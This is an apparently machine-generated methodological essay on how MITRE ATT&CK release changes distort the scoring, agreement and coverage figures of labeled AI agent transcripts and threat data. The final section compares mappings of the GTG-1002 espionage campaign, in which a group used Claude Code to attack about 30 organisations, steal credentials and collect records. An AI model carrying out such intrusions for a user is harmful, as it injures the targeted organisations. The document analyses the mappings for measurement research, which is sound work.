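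Parent-only scoring helps when the old and new codes share a parent. For example, T1053.001 for At (Linux) and T1053.002 for its successor, At, both become T1053. An old Brute Force label also matches a newer label for password guessing, which is now a sub-technique of Brute Force.

Shortening can also raise a score without correcting any labels. Suppose the agent also changes a firewall, which is T1562.004 in v18 and T1686 in v20. With full codes, the v18 labeler has four correct labels out of six and an F1 of 0.67. After shortening, T1562.001 and T1562.004 merge into a single wrong label, T1562, and F1 rises to 0.73.

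### Labelers who seem to disagree

Researchers often ask two people to label the same material and measure how often they agree, because low agreement suggests that the task is ambiguous or the instructions are unclear. If one person uses v18 and the other uses v20, they will agree on four of the five actions above, or 80%. With v6 and v20 they will agree on only one, or 20%.

Some measures, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is 0.16 for the v18 and v20 labelers, which gives a kappa of 0.76. For the v6 and v20 labelers, kappa is 0.17. A researcher who saw a kappa of 0.17 might rewrite the labeling guide or retrain the labelers, even though the two labelers had agreed about everything the agent did.

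*CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset built by hand from threat reports, uses a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha to check its labels. These measures correct for chance agreement, but they don't show whether two different codes came from different readings of an action or from different ATT&CK releases. To find out, researchers have to look at the pairs of codes where the labelers differed. If one person always writes T1562.001 where the other writes T1685, the release is the likely cause, because real disagreements tend to be less regular.

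Mixed releases can also create false agreement. Suppose an agent downloads a tool from the internet, then copies it to a second computer. A v20 labeler writes T1105 for the download and T1570 for the copy. A v6 labeler overlooks the download and writes T1105 for the copy. If researchers compare only the two sets of codes, T1105 counts as a match, even though the labelers used it for different actions. Comparing the labels action by action would reveal the mistake.

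### The CIRCL study

In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) had to deal with gold labels from different ATT&CK releases for the classifier that CIRCL uses on its vulnerability database. The classifier reads short descriptions of CVEs (publicly listed software vulnerabilities) rather than transcripts, but the scoring problem is the same.

The two researchers collected expert labels for 1,207 vulnerabilities from two sets published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. One set dates from 2021 and covers about 840 vulnerabilities. The other covers about 420 that attackers are known to have exploited. In both sets, analysts had recorded up to three things for each vulnerability: the technique attackers use to exploit it, the immediate effect, and any further effect it makes possible.

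The analysts had used different ATT&CK releases for the two sets, so the same technique could appear under two codes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy give the example of T1562 and its successor. If they had left both codes in the data, the classifier would have treated them as separate techniques and learned each from only some of the examples. In testing, it could have predicted the new code for a vulnerability whose gold label was the old one, and the program would have marked a correct answer wrong.

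Mixed versions could have hurt rare techniques more, because the classifier learned only techniques with at least five training examples. If a technique had eight examples, four under each code, neither code would reach the minimum and the classifier could never suggest that technique.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoided this by following MITRE's `revoked-by` links to convert the identifiers to one release, v19.1, which has 697 current Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques. They then replaced each sub-technique with its parent technique, which left the classifier with 57 techniques to choose from. They set aside 121 of the vulnerabilities for testing.

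The study doesn't report how many labels it converted or how the classifier would have scored without the conversion. It therefore explains how mixed releases damage training and scoring but doesn't measure the damage.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also tested whether a language model could label more vulnerabilities. The best one they tried, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, reached a micro-F1 of 0.392 against the experts' labels on the 121 test vulnerabilities. Micro-F1 pools the labels from all the vulnerabilities before calculating the score. The comparison used parent techniques only, and the gold labels had already been through the conversion.

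That figure may still include some error from version differences, because the software dropped any code the language model output that was not in the current catalogue. If the model output T1562, it counted as a miss, although a `revoked-by` link could have been used to convert it to a current code.

Old codes can't explain most of the disagreement. The model's precision was 0.431, so about 57% of the codes that the software kept did not match the experts' labels, and all of these codes were current. Old codes that the software dropped could explain only some of the misses. If 3% of the experts' labels were affected and the model had named every one of them correctly with an old code, restoring those answers would raise F1 only from 0.39 to about 0.42.

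The rest is mostly ordinary disagreement. A vulnerability record describes a flaw, and the labeler has to imagine what an attacker would do with it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy write that 0.39 is within the range commonly reported for agreement between human analysts on this task. An agent's transcript records what the agent did, so agreement on transcripts should be higher.

The study also includes labels that conversion couldn't correct. CVE2CAPEC is a public database that automatically assigns techniques to vulnerabilities by following links between several security catalogues. In its 2024 data, T1562.003, which covers interfering with a computer's command history, appears on roughly half of the labeled vulnerabilities. The code is out of date, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that it was unjustified on most of those records. Converting it to its successor, T1690, would make those labels current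 but still wrong.

### How much labelers disagree within one release

People disagree about ATT&CK labels even when they use the same release. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which two people labeled the same threat reports for the AnnoCTR dataset. Comparing the sets of techniques they found in each document gave an F1 of only 54%. To show why this happens, Meng and colleagues give the example "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert might think the attacker extracted the credentials from memory and choose OS Credential Dumping. Another might think someone had left them in an insecure place and choose Unsecured Credentials.

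Meng and colleagues also cite a comparison of three major security products. For 51% of the malicious items that the products detected in common, their technique labels did not overlap at all. They attribute this to unclear boundaries between techniques. If the products used different ATT&CK releases, that would cause some of the same mismatches, so the 51% may include version error.

One of their own tests is more informative because it used the same ATT&CK version throughout. They trained an existing classifier, TTPXHunter, on short examples that MITRE had written about attackers' behaviour. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual techniques, was 0.883 on similar examples it had not seen, but only 0.313 on sentences that experts had labeled in threat reports. Something other than a version change must have caused the drop, such as the longer sentences in the reports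 or differences in how people had applied the labels.

In *SoK*, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 works on automatic technique labeling and found their results largely impossible to compare. The studies used different datasets and different sets of ATT&CK labels, and many did not publish their code. The review doesn't report how much of the problem came from ATT&CK releases, and label sets can also differ because studies choose to include different techniques.

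To compare the methods fairly, Büchel and colleagues rebuilt them and tested them on the same two public datasets. According to *Beyond Single Reports*, the best F1 in those tests was 72.5%, far below 100% even with shared data and labels. Some of the errors come from techniques that are hard to tell apart in a single sentence. An attacker's change to the Windows registry, a database of system settings, might need the label Modify Registry (T1112) or the label for programs that start automatically (T1547.001), depending on the purpose of the change. Büchel and colleagues concluded that automatic labeling was not yet reliable enough to use without human review. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Current models would probably do better, but would still have trouble when the purpose is unclear.

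Büchel and colleagues also found that scores fell when the methods had more techniques to choose from. The Enterprise domain had 266 entries in v6 and has 706 in v20. A labeler tested on v20 therefore has a harder task than one tested on v6, so their scores would not be directly comparable even if each test used a single release throughout.

### When version error matters

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of version error. Suppose a labeler gives as many labels as the experts and would get an F1 of A if both used the same release. If a share S of the gold labels have different codes in the labeler's release, and the labeler is as accurate on those actions as on the others, the F1 falls to A × (1 − S).

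| F1 on the same release | 3% of codes differ | 20% of codes differ | 80% of codes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The 20% and 80% columns correspond to the v18 and v6 labels in the five-action example. The 3% column is closer to the effect of v19 on ordinary threat reports, since Impair Defenses made up 2.9% of the labels that Ryan and colleagues assigned under v17.1. The share of affected labels would be much higher in a test of whether agents can sabotage monitoring software. It would be close to zero between v19 and v20 because MITRE withdrew no Enterprise techniques in v20, although labelers could still differ over the new ones.

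Version error is therefore minor when the releases are similar and the labeler is not very accurate. For a labeler with an F1 of 0.40, a 3% difference in codes lowers the score by about 0.01. Chance can change a score by more. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's language model scored 0.465 on a sample of 30 vulnerabilities and 0.392 on the full 121. When they trained their classifier three times with identical settings, the share of expert labels among its first five suggestions ranged from 0.636 to 0.685.

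Version error is large when ATT&CK was reorganised between the two releases, as it was in 2020, or when the transcripts contain many actions whose codes changed. It also makes up a larger share of the total error as labelers improve. A labeler with an F1 of 0.95 when both sets of labels use the same release would score about 0.90 if 5% of the codes differed, so version error would be roughly half of the total.

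How far F1 falls also depends on how it is averaged. Micro-F1 falls most when the affected techniques are common in the data. Macro-F1 gives every technique the same weight, so it depends more on how many techniques changed codes. If one affected technique accounts for 30% of the actions, an otherwise perfect micro-F1 would fall to 0.70, but a macro-F1 averaged over 50 techniques would barely change.

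In CTIConnect, Cheng and colleagues split the questions for several tasks by date and found that scores typically differed by no more than two percentage points between the halves, which suggests that the age of the material made little difference. But comparing scores on older and newer reports doesn't measure version error. To measure the effect of the ATT&CK release, researchers would have to score the same answers before and after translating the codes, allowing for any mistakes in the translation.

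Even a small version mismatch can change which of two similar models scores higher. Suppose model A uses v18 codes and has an F1 of 0.90 against v18 gold labels, while model B uses v20 codes and has an F1 of 0.88 against v20 gold labels. If 3% of the codes differ between versions and each model's F1 drops by 0.03 on the other version's labels, A scores higher on v18 labels (0.90 to 0.85), but B scores higher on v20 labels (0.88 to 0.87).

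## Translating labels from one release to another

Researchers can remove most version error by translating every label to one ATT&CK release before they compare or score anything. A program can do much of this translation by following MITRE's `revoked-by` links, as *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* did. Those links don't cover deprecations or scope changes, so a good crosswalk also lists the labels that a person has to check.

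### The procedure

The program needs two data files, one from the release the labeler used (the source) and one from the release the researchers want (the target).

```
translate(code, source, target):
    old = entry with this code in source
    if there is none: stop, "not in the source release"

    new = entry with old's STIX ID in target
    while new exists and is revoked:
        new = entry that new's revoked-by link points to
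    if there is none: stop, "no successor found"
    if new is deprecated: stop, "check the transcript"

    if name, definition or tactics differ between old and new:
        add flag "read both definitions"
    if other source entries also lead to new:
        add flag "merged, keep the old code"
    return new's code and its flags
```

The first lookup can reveal that someone recorded the wrong source release. If a file recorded as v18 contains T1685, the program will stop because v18 has no such code. A person can then look for the right release in MITRE's version history, which links to dated copies of the whole ATT&CK website.

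A plain list of codes and names can't replace the source data. For example, MITRE's D3FEND catalogue lists both T1089 (Disabling Security Tools) and T1087.001 (Local Account), although the two codes were never valid in the same official release.

The loop is necessary because MITRE may later revoke the successor too. The program should look up tactics only after the loop ends, since a revoked entry can list the wrong tactic.

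The program should remove citations before comparing definitions. In v19, MITRE renamed a source cited in Modify Cloud Resource Hierarchy, which changed the definition's text but not its meaning. Otherwise, reviewers would have to read many entries in which only a citation had changed.

### From T1089 to T1685

T1089 was the v6 code for disabling security tools. Glexia's *T1089* still shows the old definition, which covers stopping security software or event logging processes and preventing tools from starting. MITRE revoked T1089 in v7 and replaced it with T1562.001.

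T1562.001 was valid until v19. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows the technique's `revoked` field changing from False to True and gives T1685 as the replacement. MITRE lists no revoked Enterprise techniques in v20, so the program stops at T1685.

A program that followed only one link would return T1562.001, which is also out of date. MITRE's 2020 crosswalk can also return outdated IDs because it covers only the move to sub-techniques.

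MITRE broadened the definition at each step from T1089 to T1562.001 to T1685. T1562.001 added blocking software updates and disabling monitoring agents in the cloud, and T1685 added blocking or redirecting the data that security tools collect. An action that fitted T1089 should therefore still fit T1685.

T1685 isn't always the most specific choice, though. If an agent stopped the Windows event log, a v6 labeler could have used T1089, which the program would translate to T1685. A labeler starting from v20 would choose T1685.001, Disable or Modify Windows Event Log. The translated label is valid, but someone would have to reread the transcript to make it more specific.

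### How each kind of change translates

Translating a label to a newer release can be easier than translating it back. When two old codes map to one new code, for example, the new code alone doesn't show which old code the labeler used.

| Change | Example | Old to new | New to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | Safe Mode Boot, T1562.009 to T1688 | Automatic | Automatic |
| Many to one | New Service and Modify Existing Service to Windows Service | Automatic, but loses detail | Needs the transcript |
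| One to many | Path Interception to three sub-techniques | Needs the transcript | Simple, but someone has to write the rule |
| Deprecation | Redundant Access, with two suggested alternatives | Needs the transcript | No reliable rule |
| Same code, narrower meaning | T1105, which lost copying within a network | Needs the transcript | Simple for T1105, but T1570 needs a rule |

Some changes that look one to one actually split a technique. Remote Desktop Protocol went from T1076 to T1021.001 in v7, and a program can follow that link. But MITRE also created RDP Hijacking from part of the old technique, according to its v7 notes. If an agent took over someone else's open remote desktop session, automatic translation would give the transcript the code for ordinary remote desktop use.

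After a merger, researchers should keep the old code in a separate column, so that they don't lose the detail it recorded.

When MITRE splits a technique, a reviewer has to choose a new label for each action that had the old one. MITRE deprecated Path Interception in 2020 and divided it into sub-techniques for three ways of getting Windows to run the wrong program. It also split Component Object Model and Distributed COM, which covered a Windows system for communication between programs, into separate entries for local and distributed use. A reviewer then has to find out whether the agent used that system on one computer or between computers.

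Even when MITRE suggests alternatives to a deprecated technique, a program can't choose between them. MITRE deprecated Redundant Access because it was too general and wrote that Valid Accounts and External Remote Services covered it well enough. If an agent kept a second way into a network, a reviewer has to check whether it used a working account, a remote access service or both. An action that fits neither may have no equivalent in the new release.

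Techniques that were narrowed are the easiest to overlook. MITRE wrote in its v7 notes that technique changes were largely due to new sub-techniques, new names or both, which suggests that an entry like T1105 (Remote File Copy) changed little. MITRE explained what T1105 lost in the note for a new technique, Lateral Tool Transfer, which it had "broken out" of Remote File Copy.

Searching the notes for that phrase gives a useful list of old labels to check. Old labels are still correct if the new entry is a sub-technique of the technique it came from, but some new entries belong elsewhere. MITRE moved Golden Ticket, which concerns forged login tickets, from Pass the Ticket to Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets. It created Protocol Tunneling from parts of two older techniques. Labels for those older techniques may now be wrong even if a program finds a valid successor.

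### The five-action example after translation

In the five-action example, the v6 labeler understood everything the agent did but had an F1 of only 0.2 against the v20 gold labels. Translating the v6 labels gives this result:

| Action | v6 label | Translated to v20 | Gold label | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a PowerShell script | T1086 | T1059.001 | T1059.001 | Yes |
| Creates a Windows service | T1050 | T1543.003 | T1543.003 | Yes |
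| Disables a security tool | T1089 | T1685 | T1685 | Yes |
| Scans for network services | T1046 | T1046 | T1046 | Yes |
| Copies a tool from one computer to another | T1105 | T1105 | T1570 | No |

Four of the five labels now match, so F1 rises to 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.8. F1 for the v18 labels rises from 0.8 to 1.0 because T1562.001 was their only mismatch.

The remaining v6 error comes from T1105. The program returns this label unchanged but flags it because its name and definition have changed since v6. A reviewer who then checks the transcript will see that the agent copied the tool within the network and will change the label to T1570, which raises F1 to 1.0.

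Researchers who skip this review would report 0.8 and might conclude that the labeler misunderstood one action. The review also requires the v6 data. If researchers compared only v18 with v20, they would see two definitions that both describe bringing files in from outside, with no sign that the label once meant something else.

### Forward and backward translation

Suppose one study labeled agent A's transcripts with v18 and a later study labeled agent B's with v20. To compare the agents, researchers could translate A's labels forward to v20 or B's labels backward to v18. The two choices can lead to different conclusions, even when nobody makes a mistake.

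| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Disables a security tool, changes a firewall, restarts in safe mode | Disables a security tool, looks up network settings, lists files |
| Techniques in v20 | T1685, T1686, T1688 | T1685, T1016, T1083 |
| Techniques in v18 | T1562 | T1562, T1016, T1083 |

In v20, each agent used three techniques. In v18, B still used three but A used only one, because v18 put all three of A's actions under Impair Defenses. Of the techniques the agents used between them, they shared one of five (20%) in v20 and one of three (33%) in v18.

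Counting sub-techniques separately would give A three entries in either release. But the researchers would then need an exact v18 code for B's T1685, which could have been T1562, T1562.001 or T1562.006. If their program always chose T1562.001, the translated labels would not distinguish stopping a security tool from blocking its reports.

Some new techniques also have no clear equivalent in earlier versions, so their labels are hard to translate backward. In v19, MITRE added a technique for attackers who ask public AI services about their targets. If agent B asked a chatbot about a company's staff, a v18 labeler might have chosen Search Open Websites/Domains or decided that no technique fitted. No link between the versions settles which, and if the program drops the label, B will appear to have done less than it did.

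Forward translation is usually better because MITRE provides links in that direction, but it requires the old study's full labels. If that study published only a total for T1562, researchers may have to translate the newer study's labels backward and accept the broader category. Either way, they should state the direction and the target release.

### Tools that find the changes

Since v13, in April 2023, MITRE has published a detailed changelog with each release, both as text for people to read and as a JSON file for programs. According to MITRE, the changelog page also provides files for showing the changes in ATT&CK Navigator.

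The changelogs sort entries into categories such as revocations, deprecations, major version changes and patches. MITRE's v19 notes link to one changelog for v18.1 to v19.0 and another for v19.0 to v19.1. Someone translating labels from v13 to v20 would have to combine at least seven of these files and could easily miss a small change.

ATT&CK Sync avoids this by showing the total difference between two releases. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense built it after struggling to keep its own projects up to date. According to the Center's *ATT&CK Sync* (2023), the tool could compare any two releases from v8 to v13 when it came out, and it has since added newer ones. The project includes a website, a sample JSON file and a sample spreadsheet that shows ATT&CK changes next to a user's own data. A labeling team could make a similar spreadsheet, listing each code it used beside the changes to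 that code.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's website reports changes field by field. For T1562.001, it lists the replacement, which is all a labeler needs to translate a label, along with the new `revoked` value, a new edit date, a new tactic and the removal of a field about detection.

Neither MITRE's detailed changelogs nor ATT&CK Sync goes back to the 2020 change from v6 to v7. To translate v6 labels, researchers need the 2020 crosswalk, MITRE's release notes and the old data. They can then use ATT&CK Sync to check for changes from v8 onwards.

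The Center also makes Mappings Editor, a web tool for people who link security controls to the ATT&CK techniques they counter. Users upload their mappings and choose a new release, and the tool flags every mapping that involves a changed entry. According to *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025), it can show changes to a technique's code, name, description and mitigations. Changes to mitigations matter for security controls but don't affect transcript labels. Bergeron and Robbins don't mention tactics, so a team that reports tactics should check them separately.

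Elastic's software for searching logs and raising security alerts flags detection rules that use the old Defense Evasion tactic or any code that MITRE revoked in v19. It also marks the affected code when someone edits the rule. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells users to replace the T1562 codes first, then decide whether each remaining Defense Evasion rule detects hiding or damage to defences. Elastic updates its prebuilt rules automatically, but customers have to remap the rules they wrote.

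Remapping a rule doesn't change its old alerts, because each alert contains its own copy of the rule's labels. A search for TA0005 can therefore return older Defense Evasion alerts together with newer Stealth alerts. Elastic suggests searching for both TA0005 and TA0112 to find everything. A database of agent transcripts would have the same problem if it saved tactic codes without the release.

### How much work a migration takes

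The best-documented migrations involve security controls rather than transcripts. In November 2024, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense began updating its mapping of Amazon Web Services security features from ATT&CK v9 to v16. *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2024) reports that MITRE had added 107 techniques and modified 480 between those versions. The team finished the update in under six weeks.

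These figures indicate the rough scale of the work but not the effort per label. Bergeron doesn't report how many people worked on the update or how many of the AWS mappings they had to change. Many of the 480 modifications may have been small edits that took seconds to check. A labeling team would also need to reopen transcripts whenever a definition didn't settle which label applied.

The Center planned to release an updated mapping every six weeks. Bergeron lists seven mappings, including those for AWS, Microsoft's Azure cloud and NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Updating all seven would take 42 weeks, but MITRE publishes a major release about every 26 weeks, so the first mapping would be out of date before the team finished the last.

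The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* is particularly large, with more than 6,300 links between controls and techniques. The Center used it for a case study of how much effort ATT&CK Sync saves. Any saving comes from finding the affected links faster, since people still have to decide whether a control works against a technique whose definition has changed.

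The mapping also lacks 144 of the 706 Enterprise entries in v20, the newest release, or about a fifth, according to Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53*. MITRE probably added many of these after the Center's last update. Translating the old links would not cover new techniques, because somebody has to consider each one for the first time.

The work of translating transcript labels depends more on the number of different codes than on the number of labels. If a study has 2,000 labels but uses only 60 codes, a reviewer needs to read at most 60 pairs of definitions, and a program can apply the simple changes to all the labels. The reviewer then returns to the transcripts only for codes that could now mean more than one thing. If one of those codes is common, such as T1105, it could still take longer to review than all the others together.

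### Relabeling from stored evidence

Researchers can relabel the original transcripts using the new definitions instead of translating the old labels. This can correct labels affected by narrowed, split or deprecated techniques, and it can apply new techniques that no old label maps to. It is possible only if the study kept its transcripts.

*IntelEX* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the ThreatPilot paper, describes relabeling a set of threat reports because many technique definitions had changed. The set contained 16 public reports, eight of which already had labels. Two analysts, each with at least two years' experience in security monitoring, compared the existing labels with the latest definitions, removed labels that no longer fit and wrote down their reasons. They then searched all 16 reports for unlabeled techniques. When the two disagreed, an expert with ten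 years' experience decided.

The work took about a month and produced 171 labels, or about 11 per report. This was slow compared with following links in a data file, although the analysts were also labeling eight of the reports for the first time. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) describes labeling attackers' behaviour by hand with v19.1 as the hardest part of building its dataset.

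Relabeling can also change labels for reasons unrelated to the release. Xu and colleagues describe a report in which attackers downloaded a file with BITS, a Windows file-transfer service. The analysts added BITS Jobs (T1197), which the paper dates to April 2023. That is probably the date of an edit, since MITRE had already assigned IDs as high as T1595 by October 2020. If so, the original labelers could have used T1197 and may have missed it, so adding it improved the gold labels but didn't correct a version error.

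New gold labels don't remove version error from the system being tested. Xu and colleagues compared their system with AttackKG, an older system that matches reports to stored templates of techniques. Against the new labels, AttackKG had an F1 of 0.338, and their system had an F1 of 0.792 with GPT-4o mini. If AttackKG's templates followed older definitions, some of its errors came from the difference between releases. To find out how many, the researchers would have to translate AttackKG's answers as well.

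New labelers also judge some transcripts differently from the original labelers. Suppose MITRE's changes affect 5% of a study's labels, while two careful people using the same release would disagree on 20%. If a new team relabels everything, most of the differences from the old labels will come from the change of people, so attributing all of them to ATT&CK would greatly overestimate the effect of the new release.

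A control can separate the effect of the new release from disagreement between labelers. The new team labels a sample of transcripts twice, once with the old release and once with the new one, without seeing the original labels. If its old-release labels differ from the originals on 18% of actions, that difference is due to disagreement between people. Comparing the team's own two sets then gives a better estimate of the release's effect, although the team may also be inconsistent with itself. Different people could label the two sets so that nobody is influenced by remembering their earlier labels, but that would bring back the differences between labelers.

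The order in which people make decisions can also affect which technique they choose. The team that used v19.1 chose the tactic first and then looked for the most specific technique. Because v19 had split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, the team had to choose between those two tactics at the start, and that choice could lead them to a different technique even if MITRE had left both techniques unchanged.

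For most studies, it makes sense to translate all the labels first and then relabel only the actions that the definitions leave in doubt. This keeps the original labelers' judgements wherever they remain valid in the new release, so the new reviewers introduce fewer differences. In the five-action example, a reviewer would need to reopen the transcript for only one action, the copied tool.

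## Comparing the technique coverage of AI agents across studies

An AI agent's coverage is the number or share of ATT&CK techniques that appear in its activity. Studies use it to compare agents with each other and with human attackers. A count such as "30 techniques" depends on how the ATT&CK version divides behaviour into techniques, and a share also depends on how many techniques that version contains.

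### Counts, shares and denominators

To express coverage as a share, researchers divide the number of distinct entries they observed by the number available. The table shows 30 observed entries as a share of the Enterprise domain in five releases, first counting only techniques, then counting techniques and sub-techniques together. The v6 and v7 totals come from MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020).

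| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries | 30 as a share of techniques | 30 as a share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v6 | 266 | 0 | 266 | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| v7 | 156 | 272 | 428 | 19.2% | 7.0% |
| v18 | 216 | 475 | 691 | 13.9% | 4.3% |
| v19 | 222 | 475 | 697 | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| v20 | 227 | 479 | 706 | 13.2% | 4.2% |

Between v6 and v7, the share represented by 30 techniques rises from 11.3% to 19.2% if only techniques are counted, but falls to 7.0% if sub-techniques are counted too. Recent changes are much smaller. Moving from v18 to v20 lowers any share of techniques by about a twentieth, so an agent at 40% would drop to about 38%.

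An agent's technique count can also be higher under v19 than under v18, even if the agent does nothing new. MITRE added nine techniques in v19 and revoked three, a net increase of six. Seven of the nine, T1684 to T1690, mostly reorganise behaviour that older entries covered.

Adding up the techniques under each tactic gives another denominator. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2020), a poster of the catalogue from when v7 was current, gives the number of techniques under each of the 12 tactics, and these add up to 184. The catalogue had only 156 techniques, but those that belong to several tactics are counted more than once. Dividing 30 by 184 rather than 156 gives 16.3% instead of 19.2%.

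Some studies calculate technique coverage with a denominator other than the ATT&CK catalogue. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tests models on a practice network and defines coverage as the fraction of 14 planted attack categories that a model completed. With software that organised their work, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reached 100%. Opus 4.6 reached at least 96%, which is consistent with half credit for one category it attempted but didn't finish (13.5 ÷ 14). Without that software, coverage was between 21% and 54%. These percentages can be compared between models on this network, but not with percentages of ATT&CK's 227 techniques.

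### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations from 832 accounts. ATT&CK v16 was current when the study period began in March 2025. MITRE replaced it with v17 in April and later released v18. Because the study maps everything to v18, changes between releases don't affect its comparisons of the first and second halves of the year. Anthropic published the results on 3 June 2026, five weeks after v19 came out.

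The study reports both shares of accounts and shares of observations, which are easy to confuse. Lateral movement, the tactic of moving from one computer to others, appears in the activity of 54 accounts, or 6.5%, but makes up 0.7% of observations. Comparing the share of accounts in one study with the share of observations in another could therefore show a ninefold difference that came entirely from the unit. An observation is probably one technique in one account's activity, however often the account used it, because the average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 techniques per account.

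The study's total of 482 also needs care. Guru and colleagues call these "unique sub-techniques" in one place and "unique techniques" in another, and a footnote explains that they come from both Enterprise and Mobile. According to MITRE, Mobile had 77 techniques and 47 sub-techniques in v18. The possible denominators are as follows:

| What the 482 might count | Available in v18, both domains | Share |
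|---|---|---|
| Techniques only | 293 | Impossible |
| Sub-techniques only | 522 | 92% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 815 | 59% |

The last reading is the most likely, because Data from Local System (T1005), one of the study's most common entries, is a technique. A reader who missed the footnote and divided 482 by the 691 Enterprise entries would get 70%.

That is at least slightly too high. The study found seven Mobile techniques under Defense Evasion alone, so at most 475 of the 482 entries are from Enterprise, or 69%. At the other extreme, if the accounts used all 124 Mobile entries, the Enterprise share would be 52%. The study reports that 99% of observations are from Enterprise, but this doesn't narrow the range, since a few observations can add many distinct entries.

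### Which of its results carry over to v20

MITRE revoked 17 Enterprise entries in v19 and none in v20, so most of the study's technique figures are still valid. Others can be only partly translated between versions.

| Result under v18 | What it implies under v20 |
|---|---|
| 69% of accounts used Develop Capabilities (T1587) | The same |
| 55.9% used Data from Local System (T1005) | The same |
| 482 distinct entries | 480 to 482 after translation, plus any new entries that fit |
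| 54.9% used Impair Defenses (T1562) | At least 54.9% used one or more of its successors |
| 84.4% used Defense Evasion | At least 54.9% used Defense Impairment, and the share for Stealth is unknown |

Translation barely changes the total of 482 because the 17 revoked entries have 15 different successors. If the accounts used all 17, the total would fall by two. A labeler who started from v20 might find more entries, since the activity could also fit some that did not exist in v18.

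The figure for T1562 is harder to use. Following the link from T1562 would assign the whole 54.9% to T1685, Disable or Modify Tools. That could be too high, because some accounts may only have changed a firewall, or too low, because T1685 also includes wiping system logs. The records for each account would settle the matter if they include sub-techniques. (The study also gives the figure as 54.8%. With 832 accounts, the two percentages correspond to 457 and 456 accounts, so the discrepancy is tiny.)

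Even without the records, 54.9% is a minimum for Defense Impairment, apart from the few actions that no longer fit the new definitions, because all of T1562's successors belong to that tactic. The maximum is probably 84.4%, the figure for Defense Evasion, since MITRE formed Defense Impairment out of that tactic. The Defense Evasion figure also includes Mobile techniques, and MITRE did not split the tactic in Mobile, so anyone updating the figure would have to separate the two domains first.

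The reused code TA0005 could also mislead anyone who compares Anthropic's study with a newer dataset. The most common tactic in Anthropic's study is Defense Evasion, while in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, which uses v19.1, it is Stealth, a narrower tactic with the same code.

The dataset contains 269 distinct techniques and sub-techniques, about 39% of the Enterprise entries in v19.1. Anthropic's coverage is higher, at 59%, but it comes from about 11 times as many observations (13,873 compared with 1,273), and a larger collection usually includes more rare techniques. For a fairer comparison, researchers could repeatedly draw 1,273 observations at random from Anthropic's records, convert their labels to the same ATT&CK release and count the distinct Enterprise entries each time.

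### Two mappings of GTG-1002

The account with the study's highest risk score belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and that MITRE describes as probably linked to China. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic and MITRE have both mapped this campaign, which offers a rare chance to compare two mappings of the same activity. Anthropic's mapping has 30 techniques across 13 tactics. MITRE has its own entry for the campaign, which it also publishes as a data file, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*.

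| | Anthropic's mapping | MITRE's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Release | v18 | v19 |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's records of the group's activity | Anthropic's public report |
| Coverage | 30 techniques | 22 techniques, or 26 entries with sub-techniques |
| Labels named in the text | Three, as examples | All of them |

The public report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. MITRE cites it for each label.

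MITRE's own file can give three different technique counts. It contains 36 technique records, but ten of these have no score and are there only so that the chart displays their sub-techniques. Leaving out those ten gives 26, and counting each sub-technique under its parent gives 22. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its count of 30 includes sub-techniques, so its total and MITRE's may not count the same thing.

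One difference clearly comes from the ATT&CK version. MITRE labels the documentation that Claude wrote throughout the attack as Generate Content (T1683), a technique it added in v19, so Anthropic could not have used it with v18.

The three techniques that Anthropic names as examples are missing from MITRE's list for other reasons, because all three are valid in both releases:

- **Archive Collected Data (T1560).** Guru and colleagues write that Claude compressed tens of thousands of stolen records. MITRE describes Claude preparing the data in text files, and labels that Local Data Staging. If MITRE's sources didn't mention compression, the mappings differ because the evidence did.
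- **Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004).** Anthropic's account has Claude collecting SSH keys, which allow remote logins, and using stolen credentials to move through a victim's cloud systems. MITRE labels the use of stolen credentials Valid Accounts. Both labels could fit the same logins, so this may be a difference of judgement.
- **Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210).** Both accounts describe an attack on a flaw in a public-facing web server, for which MITRE uses Exploit Public-Facing Application. Anthropic may have used T1210 for a later attack inside the network, or for a different reading of this one.

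Anthropic's study doesn't list all 30 techniques, so the exact overlap is unknown. If the 30 include sub-techniques, the two mappings can share at most 25 of 31 entries, or 81%. Removing T1683, the only known difference caused by MITRE's changes, raises that limit to just 25 of 30, or 83%.

To measure each cause separately, one team could label the public report with both v18 and v19, and Anthropic's records with v18. Comparing the two sets of labels for the public report would show the effect of the release. Any difference between the team's v18 labels for the report and for the records would come mainly from the evidence. Comparing its labels for the records with Anthropic's own would show how much depends on judgement.

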